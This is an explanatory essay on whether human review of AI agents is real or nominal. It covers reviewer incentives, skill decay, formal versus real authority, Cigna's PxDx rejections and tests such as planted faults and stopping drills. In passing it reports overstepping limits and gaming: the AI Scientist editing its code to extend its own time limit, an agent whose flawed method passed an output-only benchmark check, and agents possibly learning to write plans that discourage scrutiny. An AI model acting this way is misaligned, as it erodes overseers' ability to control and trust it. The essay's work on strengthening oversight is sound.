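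Whether a company needs vigilant reviewers when errors are rare depends on the loss per error. If a fault costs $1,000, careful reading saves an average of $80 per output when 10% of outputs are wrong and $8 when 1% are, so at 1% it isn't worth $15 of a reviewer's effort. If a fault costs $50,000, careful reading still saves $400 per output at 1%, and the company loses that saving when its reviewers stop reading. Careful review is more likely to be worthwhile after an agent is promoted from worker to planner, because a planner's mistakes tend to cost more.

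The argument also assumes that the reviewer cares only about pay and effort, and can't tell which outputs are likely to be wrong. It further assumes that pay depends only on whether the final output is correct, and can't fall below zero. If the company could fine the reviewer $1,875 for each missed fault, it would get careful reading for about $19 per output when 1% are wrong, though few people would take that job. Yin and colleagues show that more elaborate rules, such as spot checks or comparing reviewers with each other, don't solve the problem if they reward only correctness.

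Many reviewers also take pride in their work or worry about their reputation, so they will read some outputs without a bonus. Effort is easier to see in a plan review than in a click on "approve", because a reviewer who has spent two hours on a plan can say which customers they called and which reports they read. The paradox is therefore a stronger argument against paying people to watch a stream of prompts than against paying them to review a few important plans.

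An agent whose errors are predictable can be much cheaper to oversee than one that makes the same number of mistakes at random. Suppose ten of 1,000 outputs are wrong and nobody knows where the errors are likely to be. Bonuses for careful reading would come to about $1.9 million. If all ten errors are among 50 outputs of a kind the agent is known to handle badly, the company can have people read only those 50, and the bonuses come to about $4,500.

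### How supervisors lose the skill to judge

Lack of practice can also make a willing reviewer less able to find faults. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about plant operators in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Engineers automate the routine running of a plant and leave the operator to watch it and take over in an emergency. The operator gets little practice at controlling the plant, and less as the automation improves, yet an emergency takes more skill than normal running.

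Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a feedback loop that starts when tired people approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as successes and train on them, agents learn to write plans that discourage scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise. They also argue that better explanations would not be enough, because people seldom read explanations closely and may trust a wrong answer more when it comes with one.

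Theirs is a position paper, and most of the evidence it cites is about using AI, not supervising agents. The feedback loop is a plausible prediction that they don't test. The measured effects are narrower:

- Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports on experienced endoscopists in Poland who used an AI tool that flags precancerous growths. In colonoscopies without the tool, the share in which they found a growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.
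- The same article describes a randomised trial by Anthropic with 52 software engineers. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz about the task they had just done, compared with 67% for the others, and did especially badly on diagnosing errors. This shows that they learned less, which is different from losing a skill they already had.
- Accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade forgot how to do several routine tasks. According to the University of Queensland's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024), their firm noticed only when a client found errors.

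Other evidence comes from reports by staff and business leaders. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), staff who plan radiation treatment said that AI saved time but had become a crutch, and some had begun to defer to it against their own experience. In a survey cited in *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), about half of business leaders said they already saw staff losing skills. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) notes that no study has measured the attention or writing ability of the same people over several years of AI use, so nobody knows how far such losses go or whether they level off.

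Companies may let skills decline even when they can see it happening. James Siderius, Rob Shumsky and Alva Taylor model this in *Use it or Slowly Lose it*, which two of them explain in the Tuck School of Business' *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*. Workers in the model don't bear all the consequences of the errors they pass on. They check the AI if it is predictably bad, and don't need to if it is perfect. Problems arise when the AI is right often enough that people stop checking but wrong often enough to do damage. A company then has to pay more to keep people engaged, and a better AI can lower its profit. People who disengage also lose skill, faster in complex work, which makes them worse at checking later.

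In highly complex work, the model often leads to one of two extremes: mostly non-experts who rely on AI, or experts who stay fully engaged. In the model, training that makes skills easier to relearn can even reduce vigilance if people assume they can catch up later. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) finds in a separate model that even a manager who fully foresees the loss of skill may accept it for the sake of output today.

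### Supervising planners without planning

A developer at the booking company learned to judge priorities by choosing which faults to fix and finding out which ones customers cared about. Once the planner makes that choice, the developer gets much less of that experience. The developer's judgment may last for years, but the person who replaces them may never have planned a week's work. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop", and add that senior people put their knowledge into the data that trains AI to replace them.

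*The Institutional Window* gives a formula for how much work people have to keep in order to maintain a skill. Let *h* be the share of cases in which a person is fully engaged, *π* the AI's failure rate, *φ* the rate at which people learn from engaging with a failure, and *γ* the rate at which skill fades without engagement. Skill holds steady when *φπh* is at least *γ*(1 − *h*), so the smallest share that preserves it is

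*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*)

Suppose skill fades a tenth as fast as people learn from failures, so *γ*/*φ* is 0.1. People then have to engage fully with 50% of cases if the failure rate is 10%, and with 91% if it is 1%. The paper's own calibrations, which aren't measurements, give 75% for software and 92% for radiology.

At those levels, there would be little point in having the agent. But this version of the formula assumes that people learn only when the AI fails. If they learn a fifth as much from checking a correct output as from a failure, the shares in the example fall to 26% and 32%. A more reliable AI still requires slightly more engagement. The company should therefore care a great deal whether its reviewers learn from good plans. A reviewer who works out why the planner chose these six faults, and later finds out what happened, probably learns more than one who looks for mistakes and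 moves on.

It is less clear how much of a subordinate's skill a manager needs. Anthropic's study of coding sessions suggests that people can supervise without full expertise, but its users were directing an agent on tasks they had chosen. In Ma and colleagues' study, only experts noticed that their own model was circular. Issues in Science and Technology's *The AI Expertise Paradox* argues that senior decision-makers still need deep expertise, which they acquire through the kind of struggle that AI removes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) similarly argues that AI researchers could lose the detailed knowledge of their systems that they need to spot errors. Neither argument shows how much practice is enough.

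A supervisor of planners probably needs to remember how to tell which faults matter, but not how to patch the invoice. A supervisor of an orchestrator also has to recognise when an agent's work is unfinished, which may take some of the worker's skill.

### What helps

Shorter shifts are the cheapest remedy. Half of the decline in attention happens in the first 15 minutes, so a break every two hours is too late for someone who approves prompts. Blocks of 15 to 30 minutes, with a different kind of work in between, would be better. That timing comes from monotonous laboratory tasks, so it is a poor guide to plan reviews. A reviewer who stops every 20 minutes may spend much of the next block recalling what the plan was about. Shorter shifts also don't address people's tendency to miss problems that are rare.

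Forcing people to slow down seems to work less well than one might expect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods that failed to remove people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, including a delay before answering and live feedback about which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. Filming people improved their detection overall but didn't reduce this tendency. A company that disables the "approve" button for ten seconds shouldn't assume that its reviewers will spend that time reading.

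Planting faults has better support. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of trials. When the researchers added 50 trials that always contained the letter, and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. Later experiments suggest that the extra trials work by making targets seem more common, and mainly help people find targets that resemble the planted ones. Airport screeners already work with a similar system, which projects images of weapons into scans of real bags.

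*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. If planted faults have to resemble real ones, planting obvious errors in the booking company's plans won't help reviewers notice bad priorities. The company could instead plant old plans that turned out badly, edited to look current. If one plan in ten is an old one, the reviewers spend three of their 30 hours on plans that nobody will carry out, but the company can also measure what share of the planted plans they catch.

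Planted faults can also solve the pay problem. Yin and colleagues propose a bonus for each planted fault that a reviewer catches. If 5% of items contain one, and careful reading costs $15 per item and finds 80% of faults, a bonus of $375 is enough to cover the cost of reading. The company pays it on 4% of items, or $15 per item on average, however rare the agent's own errors become. This works only if reviewers can't tell which faults are planted.

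A company can also pay reviewers for each real fault they find. When 1% of outputs are wrong, the bonus has to be $1,875 per fault, but it again averages $15 per item because the company no longer pays for outputs that were correct anyway. But the reviewer would earn it only once in every 125 items, and somebody would have to decide whether each reported fault was genuine. People could argue a lot about whether a plan's priorities were wrong.

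Experiments give some support for paying reviewers to find faults. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that higher rewards for rare targets helped people find them, though how often a target appeared mattered more. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses improved results when they were aimed at cases where human judgment was likely to add the most, but fixed bonuses did not. The targeted bonuses also increased mental effort, and people finished fewer tasks. A company that pays reviewers to find faults should therefore lower its review quotas.

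Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, so that its answer doesn't influence them, though they acknowledge that people may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. For a small fix, forming a view first can mean doing most of the work, but for the Monday plan the reviewer could list the three most important faults from the sixty reports and then compare that list with the agent's. The wording of the question may also matter. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which the effect of rarity disappeared when people picked the item most like the target instead of saying whether a target was present. The effect came back in another study when people then had to decide whether the item they had picked was really a target. Asking "Which of these six faults would you drop?" instead of "Is this plan acceptable?" may get a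 reviewer to read more closely, but they may still approve too readily at the end.

Rotating supervisors through hands-on work is the most direct way to counter skill loss, but they may need a lot of it. The Polish endoscopists still worked without the AI tool on some days, and their unaided detection fell anyway. How people work on the days with AI may matter too. The Tuck researchers mention early evidence that software engineers who ask an AI to explain its reasoning learn more than those who copy its output.

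The booking company could have its supervisor plan one Monday in four from the original reports, before seeing the planner's version. If that takes a day, it averages about two hours a week, as much as reviewing one plan. The supervisor would practise choosing among all sixty faults and could investigate any differences between the two plans. One plan in four is far below the 75% that *The Institutional Window* calculates for software, so the company should watch whether the supervisor's choices get worse over time and increase the share if they do.

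## Test whether human oversight has become nominal

A person who approves every plan has the right to decide what an agent does, but the agent may still be making the decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Oversight is nominal when the person still has formal authority but the agent has acquired real authority.

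### Who really decides

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed boss picks the project they prefer, whatever the subordinate proposes. If only the subordinate is informed, the boss approves the proposal, having no basis for choosing anything else. If neither is informed, nothing happens, because a project picked blindly could be a disaster. The subordinate's choice therefore stands uncontested with probability

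(1 − *E*) × *e*

Suppose a developer at the booking company understands 70% of the worker's fixes well enough to choose differently, and the agent is informed 90% of the time. The agent then has real authority over 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of the fixes.

Promotion lowers *E* because the reviewer needs more information about each decision, and much of it isn't in the plan. If a plan takes two hours to understand and the developer has ten hours a week for review, they can be informed about five plans a week. If the planner writes ten a week, *E* can't exceed 50%, and the agent has real authority over at least 45% of them. Supervising more planners lowers *E* further. If five planners write fifty plans a week between them, *E* can't exceed 10%, and the agents have real authority over at least 81%. The developer's formal authority hasn't changed, because they can still reject any plan.

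For AI agents, the share of decisions that nobody contests may be even higher than 81%. The subordinate in the model proposes nothing when uninformed, but an AI agent usually produces a plan anyway, which brings the share closer to 1 − *E*, or 90%.

Aghion and Tirole also found an advantage in having an overloaded boss, because subordinates work harder to find good projects when the boss is less likely to overrule them. An AI agent presumably doesn't need that encouragement, so a company gains less by leaving it alone.

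An uncontested decision does no harm if an informed person would have made the same one. If that is true of 90% of the agents' choices, about 8% of all decisions (81% × 10%) are uncontested and different from what the company would have wanted. The company can't observe *E* directly, but it can test for signs that *E* is low.

### Compare the time available with the time needed

A person who has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, without breaks. If each decision takes ten minutes to understand, the person can review at most 48, or 12%, however conscientious they are.

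Just reading the agents' log can take longer than 72 seconds. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Their log was 7,230 words long, which would take about 29 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

A company can ask someone who knows the subject to review a few decisions of each kind and explain them afterwards. The shortest review that produces a good explanation shows how much time that kind of decision needs. The company can multiply each time by the number of decisions of that kind, add up the results, and compare the total with the hours its reviewers have. Average time per decision can mislead because some decisions take much longer than others. If 380 of the 400 decisions take 30 seconds and the other 20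 take ten minutes, one person can review them all in six and a half hours. But if that person spends 72 seconds on every decision, they spend more time than the easy ones need and too little to understand the hard ones.

Reviewers can't be examining everything if the total time needed for review exceeds the hours they have available. Even when they have enough time, they may not be reading what they approve. Timestamps are weak evidence that they are, because a reviewer who approves a plan an hour after opening it may have spent part of that hour on something else.

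### 1.2 seconds per claim

A well-known example of very fast approval comes from health insurance. In 2023 the American news organisation ProPublica, with The Capitol Forum, reported on the insurer Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system. Software compared claims with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for each diagnosis, and the company's doctors then signed the rejections in batches. According to internal documents, they rejected over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 50,000 hours at ten minutes per claim.

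Former employees said the doctors didn't see patient records. In many states, a company doctor has to review a claim before the insurer can reject it for medical reasons. Maryland's insurance regulator told the reporters that doctors who simply approved the software's output would find it hard to comply with the state's rules.

Cigna told the reporters that their account was "biased and incomplete", and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) said the process speeds up payment for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. The company also asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over PxDx, arguing that the plaintiffs misunderstood how the process works and when the company uses it (InsuranceNewsNet, *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*). Cigna added that patients aren't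 denied care, because the review takes place after treatment.

PxDx worked from a fixed list and wasn't an AI agent. Many of the rejections may have been correct under the list, but 1.2 seconds is too short for a doctor to judge whether a particular patient needed a test. If the list decided the claims, the doctors' signatures added no further check.

### Plant faults and count what changes

A reviewer with plenty of time may still not recognise a bad plan. A company that plants faulty plans to keep reviewers alert can also use them to measure how often reviewers catch the faults. It should count a fault as caught only if the reviewer's response would have stopped or corrected the plan. A reviewer who writes "are we sure about this?" and then approves the plan has noticed the fault but hasn't changed the outcome. The company also needs to include sound plans in the test, since someone who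 rejects everything will catch every planted fault.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch faults. If they catch 16 of 20 planted faults, their true detection rate could be from about 56% to 94%. The result also applies only to faults like the planted ones.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Many companies already record the override rate, which is how often people reject or change an agent's decisions. If *f* is again the share of decisions that are faulty, *d* the detection rate and *a* the share of sound decisions that reviewers wrongly reject, then

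override rate = *f* × *d* + (1 − *f*) × *a*

Very different reviewers can produce the same rate:

| Decisions that are faulty | Faults caught | Sound decisions rejected | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 0% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 8% | 0% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 5% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A 0.8% override rate can come from a good reviewer with a reliable agent or a poor reviewer with an unreliable one. The reviewer in the last row rejects one decision in twenty at random and appears as active as the careful reviewer above. A company that sets a target for overrides may get more of these random rejections.

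The rate becomes useful when the company also knows how many decisions were faulty. Suppose a reviewer correctly rejects ten of 1,000 decisions. Someone else then thoroughly examines 100 of the 990 approved decisions and finds that eight are faulty. That suggests about 79 of the 990 are faulty. The reviewer therefore caught ten of about 89 faulty decisions, or 11%, which is strong evidence that the oversight is nominal.

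A clean audit is less conclusive. If the second person finds no faults in the 100, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the approved decisions are faulty. There could still be up to 30 faults among them, in which case the reviewer caught only a quarter of all the faults. The audit works only if the second person can recognise a fault, which is harder with plans. It also misses faults that people correct informally before they approve a plan.

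### Find out who supplied the information

Someone who reads only the agent's summary can disagree with its reasoning but can't discover what it left out. In a computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the test's permitted range and was marked correct. The researchers found the problem only when they looked at how the agent had reached its answer.

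This is a clear 2026 example of an agent's work passing a check that covered only the output, although it was a benchmark and nobody relied on the result. Asking the agent to explain its work afterwards might not have helped, because such explanations can be incomplete or wrong.

To test whether oversight has become nominal, a company can take a sample of approvals and list everything the reviewer consulted for each one. It then crosses out whatever the agent wrote, selected or could have edited. If nothing remains, the reviewer saw only information the agent controlled, and the approval mostly shows that the plan was consistent with itself. The list can make reviewers look better informed than they are, because a reviewer may open a customer's contract without reading it.

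An independent check can be quick. The lead researcher on the fly project plotted the movements of a fly's left and right front legs, which alternate when it walks. If they didn't alternate in the plot, he knew something had gone wrong. But a quick check catches only some faults. When an agent passes data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one, it can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The legs would still alternate in the plot, so it would look plausible. At the booking company, a call to the two hotel chains would reveal the contract problem but not whether the agent had misread the other reports.

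### Try to stop the agent

Even an informed reviewer has no control unless they can notice a problem, understand it and stop the agent before the damage becomes permanent. Suppose an agent starts emailing a wrong price to 5,000 customers, at 100 emails a minute. An alert appears after ten minutes, the reviewer sees it 15 minutes later, takes ten minutes to work out what has happened and needs one more to stop the agent. By then 3,600 emails have gone out. If the system held every email for an hour before sending it, the same reviewer could have stopped them all.

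A company can measure how quickly people respond by running unannounced drills on a copy of the system. People will seem faster than they usually are if they expect the drill, and a mid-morning drill won't show how they respond at night. The company should also check what the stop button stops. If an orchestrator has already assigned work to eight agents, halting the orchestrator may leave those agents running.

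Some actions can be neither stopped nor reversed. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that an automatic shutdown works only if someone can specify in advance what should trigger it. An agent's actions can be undone only if there is a safe earlier state to return to, and there may not be one after the agent makes a payment or publishes a message.

### Compare the tests with research and the law

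From their fieldwork, Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight has four components: knowledge of what the agent can and can't do, observation of what it does, control over how it works, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three. They find that developers tend to provide ways to intervene and sometimes to control the agent, but neglect knowledge and observation, partly because adding an approval prompt is easier than showing clearly what an agent has done. Oversight is therefore more likely to fail the tests of time, detection and information than a test of whether the stop button works. Their detailed evidence comes mostly from one laboratory, so it is better evidence of how oversight fails than of how often it does.

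In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act covers similar ground. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The tests compare with the two frameworks as follows:

| Test | Component of effective oversight | What Article 14 says people must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Time available against time needed | Observation | Monitor the system, with no minimum time |
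| Planted faults | Knowledge | Detect anomalies and be aware of over-reliance |
| Overrides against known faults | Intervention | Disregard, override or reverse an output |
| Independent information | Observation and knowledge | Interpret the output correctly |
| Stopping drills | Control and intervention | Halt the system in a safe state |

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. Under the European Parliament and Council's amending law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses in listed areas such as education and justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the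 AI Act* (2026).

The guidance was also unfinished in late 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems count as high-risk and leave the requirements to later guidelines. A draft European standard on human oversight appeared in August as part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body, which took comments until 7 October. The draft has sections on reaction time, overload, testing for over-reliance, and cases where people can't intervene in real time, so the final standard may require some of these tests.

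Article 14 probably won't cover the booking company's planner, because choosing which software faults to fix isn't one of the listed uses. Even where it applies, compliance won't prove that oversight is real. As Gardhouse and colleagues read the Act, providers must make oversight possible, but the organisations that use the systems have few duties to carry it out. Those organisations must assign competent people with the necessary training and authority, and monitor the system. A provider could supply a clear display and a working stop button, and an employer could still give its reviewer only 72 seconds per decision.

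*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. A company could measure this directly for low-risk decisions by letting a random half go ahead without review and comparing the harm from the two halves. If the harm is about the same, the review isn't achieving much. Skipping review wouldn't be acceptable for decisions that could cause serious harm, so the company has to rely on the other tests for those.

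### Governing without approving

A person can control an agent without approving each of its decisions. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), Baum, Kiener and colleagues give the example of a research leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. The agent saves little time if the leader approves every reply, but a leader who looks only at overall patterns may miss a breach of confidence. The paper proposes that the leader set goals, rules and conditions for escalation in advance, let the agent work, and then inspect the results and revise the rules.

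This resembles management by exception, and it can be efficient because a good rule prevents a whole class of mistakes that someone approving decisions would have to catch one at a time. Baum and colleagues still want a person to step in when the agent meets a condition for escalation, so their proposal supplements other oversight.

This kind of oversight scores badly on the time test. If someone spends ten hours writing limits and the agent then makes 20,000 decisions, that is 1.8 seconds of human time per decision, hardly more than at Cigna, and the override rate may be zero. The company therefore needs other ways to tell whether the person is governing the agent or has given up control.

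A company can test the limits a person wrote for an agent by applying them to past decisions that turned out badly. If the limits would have blocked or escalated 12 of 20 bad decisions, their detection rate is 60%, which the company can compare with a reviewer's. The company should choose decisions that the person didn't have in mind when writing the limits.

The agent must also be unable to change its own limits. Passi and Singh describe tests of The AI Scientist, a research system from Sakana AI, in which the developers limited how long an experiment could run. When experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to give itself more time. A company can check whether its limits hold by having an agent attempt forbidden actions in a copy of the system.

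Limits on the size of a loss are more dependable than lists of forbidden actions, because they don't require anyone to foresee what will go wrong. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an AI agent that ran a small vending business at the Wall Street Journal's offices. The agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Few people would have thought to forbid buying live fish, but a weekly spending cap would have limited the damage anyway.

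Someone who governs in advance should also be able to show what they have learned. If they inspect a random sample of decisions each month and change the limits in response, there will be a record of it. If the limits haven't changed in a year even though the company has replaced the model twice, probably nobody is inspecting anything. Complaints can't replace sampling. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal against a PxDx rejection, so appeals would not have revealed most errors in its list. One patient whose case ProPublica followed won only when an outside doctor reviewed it, seven months after his blood test.

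Finally, the company has to be honest about what the person does. Cigna's list was a set of limits written in advance. The doctor who led its development told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims, and defended the system as a cheap way to refuse unneeded care. But a rejection letter carried a doctor's signature and described the test as not medically necessary. If Cigna had presented these rejections as automatic, patients and regulators would have known to question the list.

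Governing in advance works better for workers than for planners. Baum and colleagues note that a self-driving car can respond correctly to every hazard and still fail to follow its owner's preference for safety over speed. A planner can also stay within its budget, touch no forbidden code and still choose the wrong six faults. Limits reduce the harm a bad plan can do, but they don't make the plan good. The booking company would also have to give the planner its priorities, such as putting customers whose contracts end this quarter first, and update them when circumstances change.

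### What to do when a test fails

The company with 400 daily approvals can respond in four ways. It can add people. At ten minutes each, the decisions take 67 hours a day, which would require nine people working eight-hour days without breaks, or twelve who spend 70% of their time reviewing. It can slow the agent to what one person can review, about 33 decisions a day at the same 70%. It can narrow the agent's authority so that the agent settles routine cases within fixed limits and brings only 33 of the 400 to a person. Or it can openly acknowledge that the agent decides for itself.

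The choice depends on how much a fault costs. If 1% of decisions are faulty and a $12.50 review finds 80% of faults, the earlier rule for escalation justifies reviewing every decision only when a fault costs more than about $1,560. When faults cost more than that, the company should hire the reviewers or take those decisions away from the agent.

The remedy also depends on which test failed. Adding reviewers will help if the current ones are short of time, but not if none of them can recognise a bad plan. In that case, the company needs reviewers who know the subject, or it should stop letting the agent make that kind of decision. Reviewers who depend on the agent's summary need access to customers and records. If people can't stop the agent in time, a delay before each irreversible action may be enough.

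A company that accepts autonomy should stop collecting approvals that mean nothing. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had no real way to prevent, and a reviewer with 72 seconds per decision is in that position. The company should instead record that no person reviews these decisions, name someone who is responsible for the limits, estimate the losses it expects, and tell the people affected how to challenge a decision.

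The law sometimes rules this out. An insurer can't declare its rejections automatic where the rules require a doctor to review them, and once Article 14 applies, providers will have to design high-risk systems for effective human oversight. Adding a reviewer won't avoid that requirement, because the law firm Arthur Cox notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't remove a system's high-risk status. If a company bound by such rules can't provide enough capable reviewers, it has to slow the agent down or give it less to decide.
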